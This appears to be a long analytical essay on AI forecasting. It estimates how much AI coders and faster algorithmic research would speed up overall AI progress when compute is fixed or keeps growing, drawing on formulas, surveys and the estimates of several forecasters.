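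For a forecast in which compute stays fixed, the lower share is the safer starting point, because gains from using old methods at a larger scale would stop. That share could still be too low. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently kept improving for about a year while training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Forethought adds that large models may benefit from methods that nobody could have discovered at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the rate of progress at that scale may be a poor guide to the rate at the compute levels companies use now.

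## Working out what faster algorithmic progress does when compute stays fixed

A forecaster who has estimated the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms can work out how much faster AI would have progressed if algorithms had improved several times faster while compute stayed fixed. "Fixed" can mean that compute keeps growing as it would have anyway, so a company that would have used five times more each year still does. It can also mean that companies freeze the amount, so next year's models get only as much compute as this year's.

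Let *s* be the algorithmic share. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute *s* of each year's growth in effective compute and training compute contributes 1 − *s*. If algorithms improve *m* times faster, their contribution becomes *s* × *m*. Compute still contributes 1 − *s* on its old path, and nothing if companies freeze it. Relative to the old pace, the speed of overall progress is therefore

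compute on its old path: (1 − s) + s × m

compute frozen: s × m

| Speed of algorithms | Old path, s = 0.4 | Old path, s = 0.5 | Old path, s = 0.6 | Frozen, s = 0.4 | Frozen, s = 0.5 | Frozen, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3x | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5x | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10x | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

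If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms account for 40% to 60% of progress, algorithmic gains are about 3x to 10x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a similar range: the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland's best guess is 6.3x a year from software and 4.5x from compute, which puts software's share at 55%.

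With compute fixed, algorithms have to improve 1/*s* times faster to keep overall progress at its old pace, where *s* is the share of that progress that came from algorithms. If *s* is 0.4, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress leaves overall progress 20% slower than before. Fixing compute always subtracts 1 − *s* of the old pace, so it matters a great deal when the algorithmic speedup is small and much less when it is large.

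Compute growth could also slow without stopping. If it continues at *c* times its old rate, progress is (1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × *m* times as fast as before. With *s* at 0.5, *m* at 5 and *c* at 0.5, progress is 2.75 times as fast, midway between the two cases in the table.

### Five years of progress in two

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 5x a year from the start of 2020 to the start of 2025, so that *s* was one half. Effective compute then grew 25x a year, or about ten million-fold over the five years. If algorithms had improved five times faster, their efficiency would have grown by 5⁵, or 3,125x, each year. With compute still growing 5x a year, effective compute would have grown 15,625x a year and reached the same gain in 20 months, by September 2021. With compute frozen at its 2020 level, the same gain would have taken 24 months, until January 2022.

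In the frozen case, algorithms alone would have had to supply the ten million-fold gain, compared with the 3,125-fold gain they supplied in the actual five years. Researchers would have had to make ten years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace in two years, using 2020's chips. Even on the old compute path, they would have needed more than eight years' worth of progress in 20 months. The formulas are valid only if the necessary ideas existed and researchers could have found them without the larger models of later years.

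The same factors apply to future progress. If a milestone is 60 months away at the present pace, a fivefold algorithmic speedup brings it to 20 months on the old compute path and 24 with compute frozen. A twofold speedup gives 40 and 60 months, and a tenfold one gives 11 and 12. On the old path, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress saves 20 months, while going from five times to ten times saves only nine more. The share *s* matters less here than the multiplier *m*. With *m* at 5, raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the time from 23 to 18 months on the old path and from 30 to 20 with compute frozen.

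All these times assume that algorithms reach their new speed on the first day. If the speedup starts after *d* months and compute stays on its old path, the time to the milestone is

d + (60 − d) / 3

because the first *d* months pass at the old pace and the rest of the work goes three times as fast. The next table also includes a speedup that builds steadily, with algorithms going from their normal speed to five times that speed over five years. In the frozen column, companies stop adding compute at the start.

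| When algorithms reach 5x speed | Compute on its old path | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 months | 24 months |
| After 2 years | 36 months | 43 months |
| After 4 years | 52 months | 62 months |
| Steadily over 5 years | 37 months | 47 months |

A speedup that comes four years late brings the milestone forward by only eight months. If compute is frozen in the meantime, the milestone arrives two months later than if nothing had changed. If the speedup is gradual and compute stays on its old path, algorithms are progressing only about 3.5 times faster when the milestone arrives. Help from AI would presumably build up similarly, since it depends on how good the AI already is. Applying its final multiplier to the whole period would therefore give too early a date.

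### When tenfold means fivefold

Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten, where tenfold algorithmic progress makes AI progress only five times faster, is the frozen-compute case with *s* at 0.5. If compute stays on its old path, AI progress is 5.5 times faster. Reading a progress multiplier of ten as tenfold AI progress therefore overstates the speedup by about a factor of two. For a milestone 60 months away, the resulting error is only six months, since with compute frozen the milestone arrives in 12 months instead of six. The error in months is larger for small multipliers. With compute frozen, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress leaves the milestone 60 months away, when a reader might have expected 30.

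Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the overall speedup is about half the algorithmic one when the multiplier is high, and they apply this to a survey. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how fast overall AI progress would be if each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as before. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that to get an algorithmic speedup of 10. Solving the old-path formula for *m* gives 9, because half of normal progress would have come from compute anyway. Doubling overstates *m* by one when the share is one half. The error hardly matters for an overall speedup of 20, but for an overall speedup of 1.5, doubling gives an algorithmic speedup of 3 instead of 2.

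Elsewhere in their forecast, the multiplier does not need to be halved. They define it for a company that can increase its largest training run by no more than about 1%, and they measure the distance between milestones in years of algorithmic progress on fixed hardware. For example, unless the first superhuman coder can already automate all of AI research, they expect that human researchers would need about four years to build an AI that can, working without the coder's help. At five times the speed, this takes a little under ten months. Counting in years of overall progress gives the same result. Half of normal progress comes from compute, so the distance becomes two years and the multiplier becomes 2.5. Halving the multiplier but not the distance would count the missing compute twice.

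The conversion is necessary for METR's trend in time horizons because better algorithms and growing compute both produced that trend. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation of when a superhuman coder will arrive makes the conversion by averaging the speed of algorithmic progress and the speed of compute growth, which is the old-path formula with *s* set to 0.5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also reply to a broader claim, that compute is the dominant driver of AI progress. They distinguish four versions of it, each of which affects the formulas differently:

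- If training compute matters far more than algorithms, *s* is small.
- If experiments matter far more than researchers, AI help cannot raise *m* very much.
- If algorithms mostly improve by adapting to larger scale, *s* × *m* overstates progress with compute frozen.
- If algorithms will be close to their limits by the time AI can do all the research, a high *m* cannot last long.

They reply that models have improved a lot for a fixed amount of compute, though they grant that distillation explains some of this. They also cite researchers who told them that better colleagues would considerably speed up algorithmic progress on the same compute, and they doubt that AI will be close to the physical limits of learning. These arguments somewhat weaken most of the points on the list, but they do little to weaken the one about adapting to scale, because developers found and tested the methods behind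 past gains while their supply of compute was growing.

### If growing compute also drives the algorithms

The formulas treat algorithms and compute as independent, so freezing one leaves the other's pace alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model algorithmic efficiency *A* improves at a rate proportional to

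A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *E* is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute grows exponentially, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the same rate. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of algorithms as well, and overall progress with it. The independent formula with *s* at 0.5 gives a loss of only a quarter.

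Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress and their number keeps growing. Halving compute growth then slows time-horizon growth by about 45%. Their equation is linear in the growth rates, so stopping compute growth would slow time-horizon growth by about 90% in the long run. With no algorithmic speedup and *s* at 0.5, the frozen formula gives a 50% slowdown.

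The long-run effect takes time to appear, and a simple case shows what happens before then. If β is 1 and companies freeze experiment compute, research adds the same absolute amount to efficiency each year instead of multiplying it. Starting from a rate equivalent to 3x a year, efficiency reaches 2.1 times its initial level after one year and 6.5 times after five, compared with 243 times after five years of steady 3x growth. If AI help made this research five times faster, efficiency would reach 6.5 times its initial level after one year but only 28.5 times after five. Ordinary research with growing compute would catch up with this faster research on frozen compute after about two and a half years. Under the frozen formula, efficiency would keep multiplying at five times the old rate and reach 243 times its initial level after a single year, so in this case the formula is roughly right only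 for the first month or so.

Whitfill and colleagues assumed this dependence on compute rather than finding it in data. The main version of their model leaves out research labour, so it excludes by assumption the possibility that AI researchers could sustain rapid progress on fixed hardware. They acknowledge that this is contestable. Past growth rates can't settle whether AI researchers could do so, because companies were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time. How large *m* can be, and whether it lasts, depends on whether AI labour could make up for missing experiments.

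The model shows how much a forecast date can depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues combined the model with OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on a simple extension of the trend.

### If better methods need larger models

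The formulas also assume that a new method saves as much compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods probably don't. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, far less compute than developers now use, a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only a 20x gain in efficiency. That is less than the 32x gain they expect over the same period from Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips.

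Forethought gives two rates of algorithmic progress, about 3.5x a year along the actual path of compute and 1.9x a year at a fixed small scale. With compute growing 5x a year, effective compute grew 17.5x a year, and only an estimated 22% of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have continued with compute frozen. This is below the 29% share for the fixed scale because the total now also includes what companies gained by running existing methods in larger models.

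With 22% in place of *s*, a fivefold algorithmic speedup makes overall progress only 1.1 times as fast when compute is frozen, so a milestone 60 months away arrives in 54 months instead of 24. If compute keeps growing as before, the milestone arrives in 32 months instead of 20, or somewhat sooner if the faster research also finds new methods that suit large models.

Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers with limited compute may fail to recognise it. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) expects that if hardware stopped growing, researchers would concentrate on methods that help at any scale. It also finds that the most valuable past advances tended to depend on compute, so this shift would probably recover only part of the loss. A share of 22% is a pessimistic estimate because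 researchers would change what they work on, and because it comes from a scale so small that many recent methods may not work there at all.

### What a tenfold rise in effective compute buys

The formulas give the growth rate of effective compute, which helps forecast a superhuman coder only if coding ability grows along with it. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this link with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. They plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the logarithm of its compute. After they corrected for models whose size and amount of training text were out of balance, lines with the same slope explained about 95% of the variation within the groups they compared.

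The slope was about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.45, or about 2.8. If this relation holds, tripling the growth rate of effective compute cuts the doubling time to a third, for example from four months to about 40 days.

The test is fairly weak because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and METR's direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than usual. The lines also flattened slightly at the top. When the researchers allowed for that, they estimated that a slowdown in compute would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two, because each further gain would require more compute than the last.

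The slope also fits the latest trend badly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts growth in effective compute at about 15x a year. At that rate, a slope of 0.45 implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. This matches the average from 2019 to 2025, but METR's recent measurements suggest a doubling time of about four months. For the horizon to double that fast, either each tenfold gain in effective compute would have to lengthen it nearly sixfold, or effective compute for coding would have to be growing by around 100x a year.

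Part of the explanation may be that algorithms have improved faster for coding than for other work. Lifland reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen more than 10x a year in mathematics and coding, compared with roughly 2.5x to 3.5x for predicting text and for general tests of knowledge. With compute growing 4.5x a year, the algorithmic share for coding would be above 60%, and a speedup in algorithms would bring a superhuman coder forward by more than the middle columns of the table suggest. But these figures measure the compute saved in matching an earlier result, and those savings are usually larger than gains at the frontier.

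Redwood Research converts algorithmic progress differently for AI that already matches top human professionals. A developer can use better algorithms to run more copies, run them faster or make them more capable. A tenfold gain could, for example, provide three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better within the human range for its profession. One standard deviation takes someone from the median to about the 84th percentile. At 15x a year, a tenfold gain takes about ten months, or 3.4 months if progress is three times as fast.

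The figure for ability comes from comparisons such as GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. GPT-4 probably had 10 to 30 times more effective compute, and its scores were 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, depending on the exam. Evidence from the game Go suggests two to four standard deviations per tenfold gain, and the relation between human brain size and IQ suggests two to six. Redwood Research calls the whole exercise speculative. It also concerns systems at the top of the human range, so it is more relevant to what happens after the first superhuman coder than to when that coder arrives.

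### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In a 2025 survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight specialists and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of a speedup much like the one in the examples above. If *s* is 0.5 and compute stays on its old path, overall progress is three times as fast when *m* is 5, which is also the multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland guess for a superhuman coder. With compute frozen, *m* would have to be 6 to produce the same speedup.

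METR defined the growth between an earlier model and a later one as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using methods from the earlier date, with about three months to adapt to the extra compute. The event counted only if at least six years' worth of this growth, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, occurred within a two-year period ending before 2029. The latest such period runs from January 2027 to the end of 2028. If progress in 2027 were only 1.5 times as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average, progress in 2028 would have to be 4.5 times as fast as that average. A speedup that began with a superhuman coder in mid-2028 would almost certainly come too late, however large it eventually became.

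This makes the median probabilities of 20% for the specialists and 8% for the superforecasters weaker evidence of scepticism than they appear. They are probabilities of a sustained acceleration by a certain date, so we can infer little from them about whether a superhuman coder would eventually cause one. The event also includes acceleration from extra compute, so the forecasts don't isolate the effect of faster algorithms.

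METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached various levels of research ability. The two groups' medians moved close together when participants assumed that AI could complete open-ended, month-long projects. Scores above human level on RE-Bench would hardly have changed either group's view, because many participants already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The groups therefore disagree partly about *m*, or how much faster research would go once AI could do it.

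METR's definition could cause confusion. Most studies of algorithmic progress measure how much less compute new methods need to match an old model. METR instead asked how much more compute old methods would need to match a new model, which can be a far larger number. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that old methods may scale so badly to new abilities that no realistic amount of compute would be enough. Two participants could therefore expect the same future models but give very different figures for the growth in effective compute. The participants' written reasons suggest that some did understand the terms differently. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AI with general human-level abilities, while the superforecasters were split.

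The participants were also few and unrepresentative. Of the eight specialists, one had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done research in machine learning. Individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two participants could have changed some of the group results greatly.

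## Estimating how much AI coders speed up algorithmic research

A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer, but it speeds up algorithmic research by less than that, because experiments still take time and need chips, and someone has to choose which ones to run. The progress multiplier depends on how much of the work is coding, and on whether plentiful coding can make up for scarce compute.

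### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes almost instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by the same factor that Kwa uses for research labour:

1 / (1 − f)

If coding takes up 90% of research time, making it instant makes research ten times as fast. Making coding 30 times as fast makes research 7.7 times as fast, and making it 300 times as fast raises that to 9.7. Further gains in coding speed add little, because other steps then take up nearly all the remaining time.

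The result also depends on what *f* measures. If *f* is a share of the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments, the formula gives the speedup of research. If *f* is a share of people's working time, as in Kwa's model, the formula gives only the gain in labour productivity, and the forecaster must then estimate how much the extra labour can achieve with the same chips.

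### Combining labour with compute

Economists often combine two inputs with the Cobb-Douglas formula:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

Here R is the amount of research done in a given time, L is research labour, C is experiment compute, and α is the labour exponent, which measures how much labour matters. If α is 0.25 and AI makes 90% of people's work almost instant, L rises tenfold and R rises by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Doubling R would take 16 times as much labour. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, an exponent of 0.25 means that it spends a quarter of the budget on people and the rest on compute.

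The AI coders run on chips that could have run experiments, but this lowers R only slightly. If the coders use 5% of the compute, R falls by about 4%.

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Other formulas don't allow this. One is the weighted harmonic mean:

R = 1 / (α / L + (1 − α) / C)

If compute stays at its original level (C = 1), R cannot exceed 1 / (1 − α), however much labour the company adds. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute as the part that doesn't speed up. The table compares the two formulas for exponents of 0.25 and 0.6. The last row shows 30 AI copies per person, each working 30 times faster, as if AI could do all research labour and not only the coding.

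| Increase in labour | Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.25 | Harmonic, α = 0.25 | Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.6 | Harmonic, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100x | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 2.5 |
| 900x | 5.5 | 1.3 | 59 | 2.5 |

A small increase in labour has almost the same effect under both formulas, so a company can't easily tell from its ordinary hiring which one is right. For a superhuman coder, the formulas give very different results. To reach a progress multiplier of five under Cobb-Douglas, a company would need about 15 times as much labour if α is 0.6, which means automating 93% of people's work. If α is 0.25, it would need 625 times as much, or 99.8% automation. Under the harmonic formula, it could not reach five with either value of α.

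### Can coders make up for scarce compute?

Evidence from other sciences favours a ceiling on how much AI coders can speed up research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, research output behaved roughly like the harmonic mean of its inputs. Jones notes that, in economics, a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. But the study measured how people's contributions combine, so it is only indirect evidence about how programmers' work combines with chips.

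Jones's model gives a larger speedup than Amdahl's law because it lets a laboratory move money between tasks. Suppose a third of the laboratory's spending goes on tasks that machines already do, and those machines become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.5. In Jones's model, the laboratory can also spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which raises the speedup to 2.25. An AI company could do the same only by buying more chips, so most of the extra gain disappears when compute is fixed.

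In this model, progress depends far more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does them. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research would go four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would go 225 times as fast. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in fields that rely on experiments. AI research produces software but depends on experiments to find out what works.

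Informal polls of AI researchers suggest that labour matters more than an exponent of 0.25 implies. In one poll reported by Kokotajlo and Lifland, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute.

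This figure also gives an estimate for faster labour. People who work ten times faster on the same chips have a tenth as much compute for each hour of their work. If that cuts their progress per working hour to 40%, research goes 10 × 0.4 = 4 times as fast, which matches a Cobb-Douglas exponent of 0.6. For people working 30 times faster, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate to 22% and get a speedup of about seven. Their formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), gives 26%, so the speedup should be nearly eight. Replacing the 40% with the poll's original 60% would give a speedup of 14.

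The same six people thought that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. In a larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, the median answer to that question was between 1.2 and 2 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, someone who slows to 60% with a tenth of the compute should go 1.67 times as fast with ten times as much. The smaller group's answers suggest that adding compute without adding labour soon stops helping, as it would if each input limited the other. Six people's guesses can't establish the shape of the curve, but they give some support both to a large role for labour and to a formula in which compute and labour substitute for each other less easily than in Cobb-Douglas.

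### Estimates for a superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a fivefold speedup by listing ways abundant coding could get more out of the same compute. They assume coding is about 100 times faster, and guess a range for how much each change would affect the speed of research.

| Change | How it affects research | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | The company can move its chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
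| Smaller experiments | Researchers favour work that needs less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Agents catch bugs early and stop experiments once the result is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Less diversity | Copies of one AI system share its blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest gain comes from letting a company concentrate its chips on whatever matters most at the time. Suppose a company's best team normally gets 20% of the experiment compute. Giving it all the compute today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and might work five times as fast.

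The effects multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 based on the assumption that errors in the five guesses are unrelated. But if compute is a tighter bottleneck than Kokotajlo and Lifland think, several of the guesses are probably too high at once. Multiplying the five low ends gives 1.9, and multiplying the high ends gives 18. They acknowledge that their real uncertainty is wider than the interval, and settle on a factor of five.

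There are good reasons for a lower estimate. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same method to an AI that can do all of AI research, they got a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high and replaced with 25. In the 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies, interviewees also estimated effects such as better debugging and smaller experiments separately. Multiplied together, these estimates came to about 14, while their direct estimates of the total speedup averaged about 5. Part of the difference may arise because the direct question was about overall AI progress, which also depends on training compute. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's own list of effects overstates the total by the same factor, the true figure is about two.

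Their list also leaves out some benefits. A superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments, and it could build many more training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Those environments could improve models even if researchers learned nothing new about algorithms.

Lifland and Jurkovic drew on this work to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, but used higher figures. Jurkovic's median multiplier is 5.5, with an 80% range of 2 to 20, and Lifland's is 8.5, with a range of 2.5 to 40. If half of AI progress comes from algorithms and compute keeps growing as before, these medians make overall progress 3.25 and 4.75 times as fast. In December 2025, AI Futures Project became less optimistic about speedups before full automation. It named this as a major reason its new model put fully automated coding about three to five years later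 than its old one.

The researcher survey behind these multipliers gives more evidence about skill than about coding speed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how many times as fast research at their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25, higher than the factor of four the forecasters had expected. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25, leaving less than a factor of two for everything else, including engineering.

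Kokotajlo and Lifland used the survey mainly to estimate a multiplier of 25 for an AI that automates all of AI research. They start with the factor of seven for people working 30 times faster, then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many people and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researchers. They roughly halve the result, to 26, because copies of one AI are less diverse than people. A superhuman coder would add speed and numbers only for coding, so the survey provides little direct support for the coder's multiplier of five to eight.

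### A bet against Amdahl's law?

One critic argued that *AI 2027* amounts to a bet against Amdahl's law. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives almost no help with ten of them, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so research can go at most 100 times faster. This limit is far above the multipliers for a superhuman coder, but below the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to later, superintelligent systems.

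They reply that Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, while AI can change which tasks are worth doing. Suppose an AI is excellent at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, at a company where carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. If researchers learned three times as much from each experiment, progress would triple even if they ran no more experiments than before, although Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to two.

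The reply is sound, but it supports the case for a superhuman coder less than the case for an AI that does all the research, because a superhuman coder needn't be better than people at choosing experiments. If a project takes two days of coding and three days of waiting and thinking, instant coding still leaves three days. To get a fivefold speedup, the company must also cut those three days to one, through changes such as smaller experiments and less waste. FutureSearch, in its own account of *AI 2027*, expected experiments lasting weeks or months to slow research more than others anticipated.

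Defenders of the forecast also argued that if an AI matches people at every research task and works 30 times faster, no task is still done at human speed, so only things outside the AI's control, above all compute, can limit the speedup. The critic largely accepted this but disagreed about the earlier stages. He argued that AI coders might speed up research less than the forecasters think, and that getting from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do everything else might take longer.

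### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the compute bottleneck by imagining a company with far less labour than today's. They compare three companies that each have 10 million chip-years of compute in total.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
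| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Skill | Median at a leading company | Usual mix | Among the best in the world |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over all its research. Its AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with people who work 50 times more slowly, so it has a very large supply of chips for each week of work but very little time to decide how to use them.

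Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labour makes research ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. This is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 25 for fully automated research, but it is not a direct estimate for an AI that only codes.

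One objection is that gains and losses needn't be symmetrical. Under the harmonic formula with α at 0.25, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 3.25 times slower, but increasing it tenfold makes research only 1.3 times faster. Someone who believes there is a ceiling on the speedup can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make much slower progress and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland answer several versions of this objection. Because large teams are hard to coordinate, they made AutomatedCorp's workforce 50 times larger than NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only five times smaller. They estimate that each difference in size then has about a threefold effect. They concede that a week is awkwardly short for getting anything done, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks.

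They are less convinced that today's balance between labour and compute is special. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten million-fold in the 12 years to 2025, and research kept advancing. They also imagine aliens who work 50 times more slowly than us and argue that faster labour would hardly help them. The aliens would be wrong, since our own researchers work faster and achieve much more. Unless we know how close we are to the point where extra labour stops helping, we have no more reason than the aliens to think we have reached it.

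This is a fair reply to someone who simply assumes that labour is no longer scarce. But companies had 12 years to adapt their methods to growing compute. SlowCorp would suffer partly because it inherited methods designed for faster workers, so its failure exaggerates how much labour matters in the long run. The aliens' argument is also less convincing if people have evidence about their own position, and the polls on compute are such evidence, although weak.

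AI researchers could also run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought points out that experiments need less compute as algorithms become more efficient, which partly offsets a fixed supply of compute. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that by the time AI has automated research, training a model roughly equal to GPT-4 might take 100 chips for a week. A company with 10 million chips could use 1% of them to train a thousand such models at once.

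Small experiments don't always show what will work in a much larger model, though. A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that AI researchers could design their methods for final training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, so that they could run many experiments close to full size. The final runs would then use perhaps a thousand times less compute, and the company would need very large algorithmic gains just to make up for that.

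### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Participants raised compute as a limit on automated AI research in 11 of the interviews, and data in five. Some thought companies could overcome the compute limit by building more, while others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth. The interviews were fairly open-ended, so the other 14 people didn't necessarily think compute was plentiful.

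Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. If they are right, a superhuman coder could give its human managers more proposals to judge and little help judging them. One researcher at an AI company was more hopeful, and expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could reliably evaluate their own answers.

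Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see new systems first, but some participants pointed out that people who already believe in this path are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate. The same biases could affect Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of friends at two of those companies. Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random. They invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They also didn't try to estimate a progress multiplier.

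### Why a speedup may not last

Even a correct multiplier describes only how much faster research goes at first. Progress then slows as researchers use up the easier ideas, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. The general form of that equation, named after the economist Charles Jones, is

S′ = R × S^(1−β)

where S is the level of algorithmic efficiency and S′ is how fast it rises. As before, R is the amount of research done in a given time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S^(1−β) and adding up over time gives

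S^β = β × T

where T is all the research done so far. Progress therefore depends on the running total, and each doubling of T multiplies efficiency by the same factor, 2^(1/β). If β is 1, efficiency doubles, and if β is one half, it quadruples.

Suppose R has been doubling every year, because companies keep adding people and chips, and AI then doubles it once and for all. In the first year the company does the research it would otherwise have done in the second, in the second year it does the third year's research, and so on. It can never get more than a year ahead of its old path. Its lead after *t* years is

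log₂(2 − 2^(−t)) years

which is seven months after one year and nearly ten months after two. Progress is twice as fast at first, but only 1.33 times as fast after a year and 1.14 times after two.

Larger multipliers also give only a limited lead. If AI makes R five times larger and gives no further help, the company's lead can grow to at most 2.3 years. Progress slows from five times the old pace to 1.7 times within a year, though the company is 1.6 years ahead by then. Jurkovic's multiplier of 5.5 gives a maximum lead of 2.5 years, and Lifland's 8.5 gives 3.1. Treating the multiplier as a permanent increase in pace can therefore make forecasts for distant milestones much too early. When Lifland added this kind of diminishing returns to his two forecasts in May 2025, his median dates for a superhuman coder became 13 and 8 months later.

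These limits on the lead assume that research would have kept growing rapidly without AI. If R would otherwise have doubled every three years, a permanent doubling could put the company up to three years ahead. If R would have stayed constant, doubling it would halve the time to every later level of efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume something close to a constant R for the time between later milestones. Their estimates of how many years the work would take people already include diminishing returns, so they can keep applying the multiplier without adjusting for those again.

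AI's help would also keep growing as AI improved. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the strength of this feedback by a number *r*, meaning that each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of AI's research labour *r* times. If *r* is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress keeps speeding up until *r* falls. Their median estimate is about 4. Tom Davidson's estimate was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI put it near or below 1 after allowing for the need for compute and data. With a superhuman coder the feedback would be weaker than any of these figures suggest, because better coding can't by itself give the company more chips or make its people better at choosing experiments.

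## Checking how much AI speeds up research today

A forecaster also needs to know today's progress multiplier. Nobody can observe it directly, so forecasters start from things they can count or time, such as lines of code and hours saved, and convert them into a multiplier in steps, most of which make the number smaller.

### From lines of code to algorithmic progress

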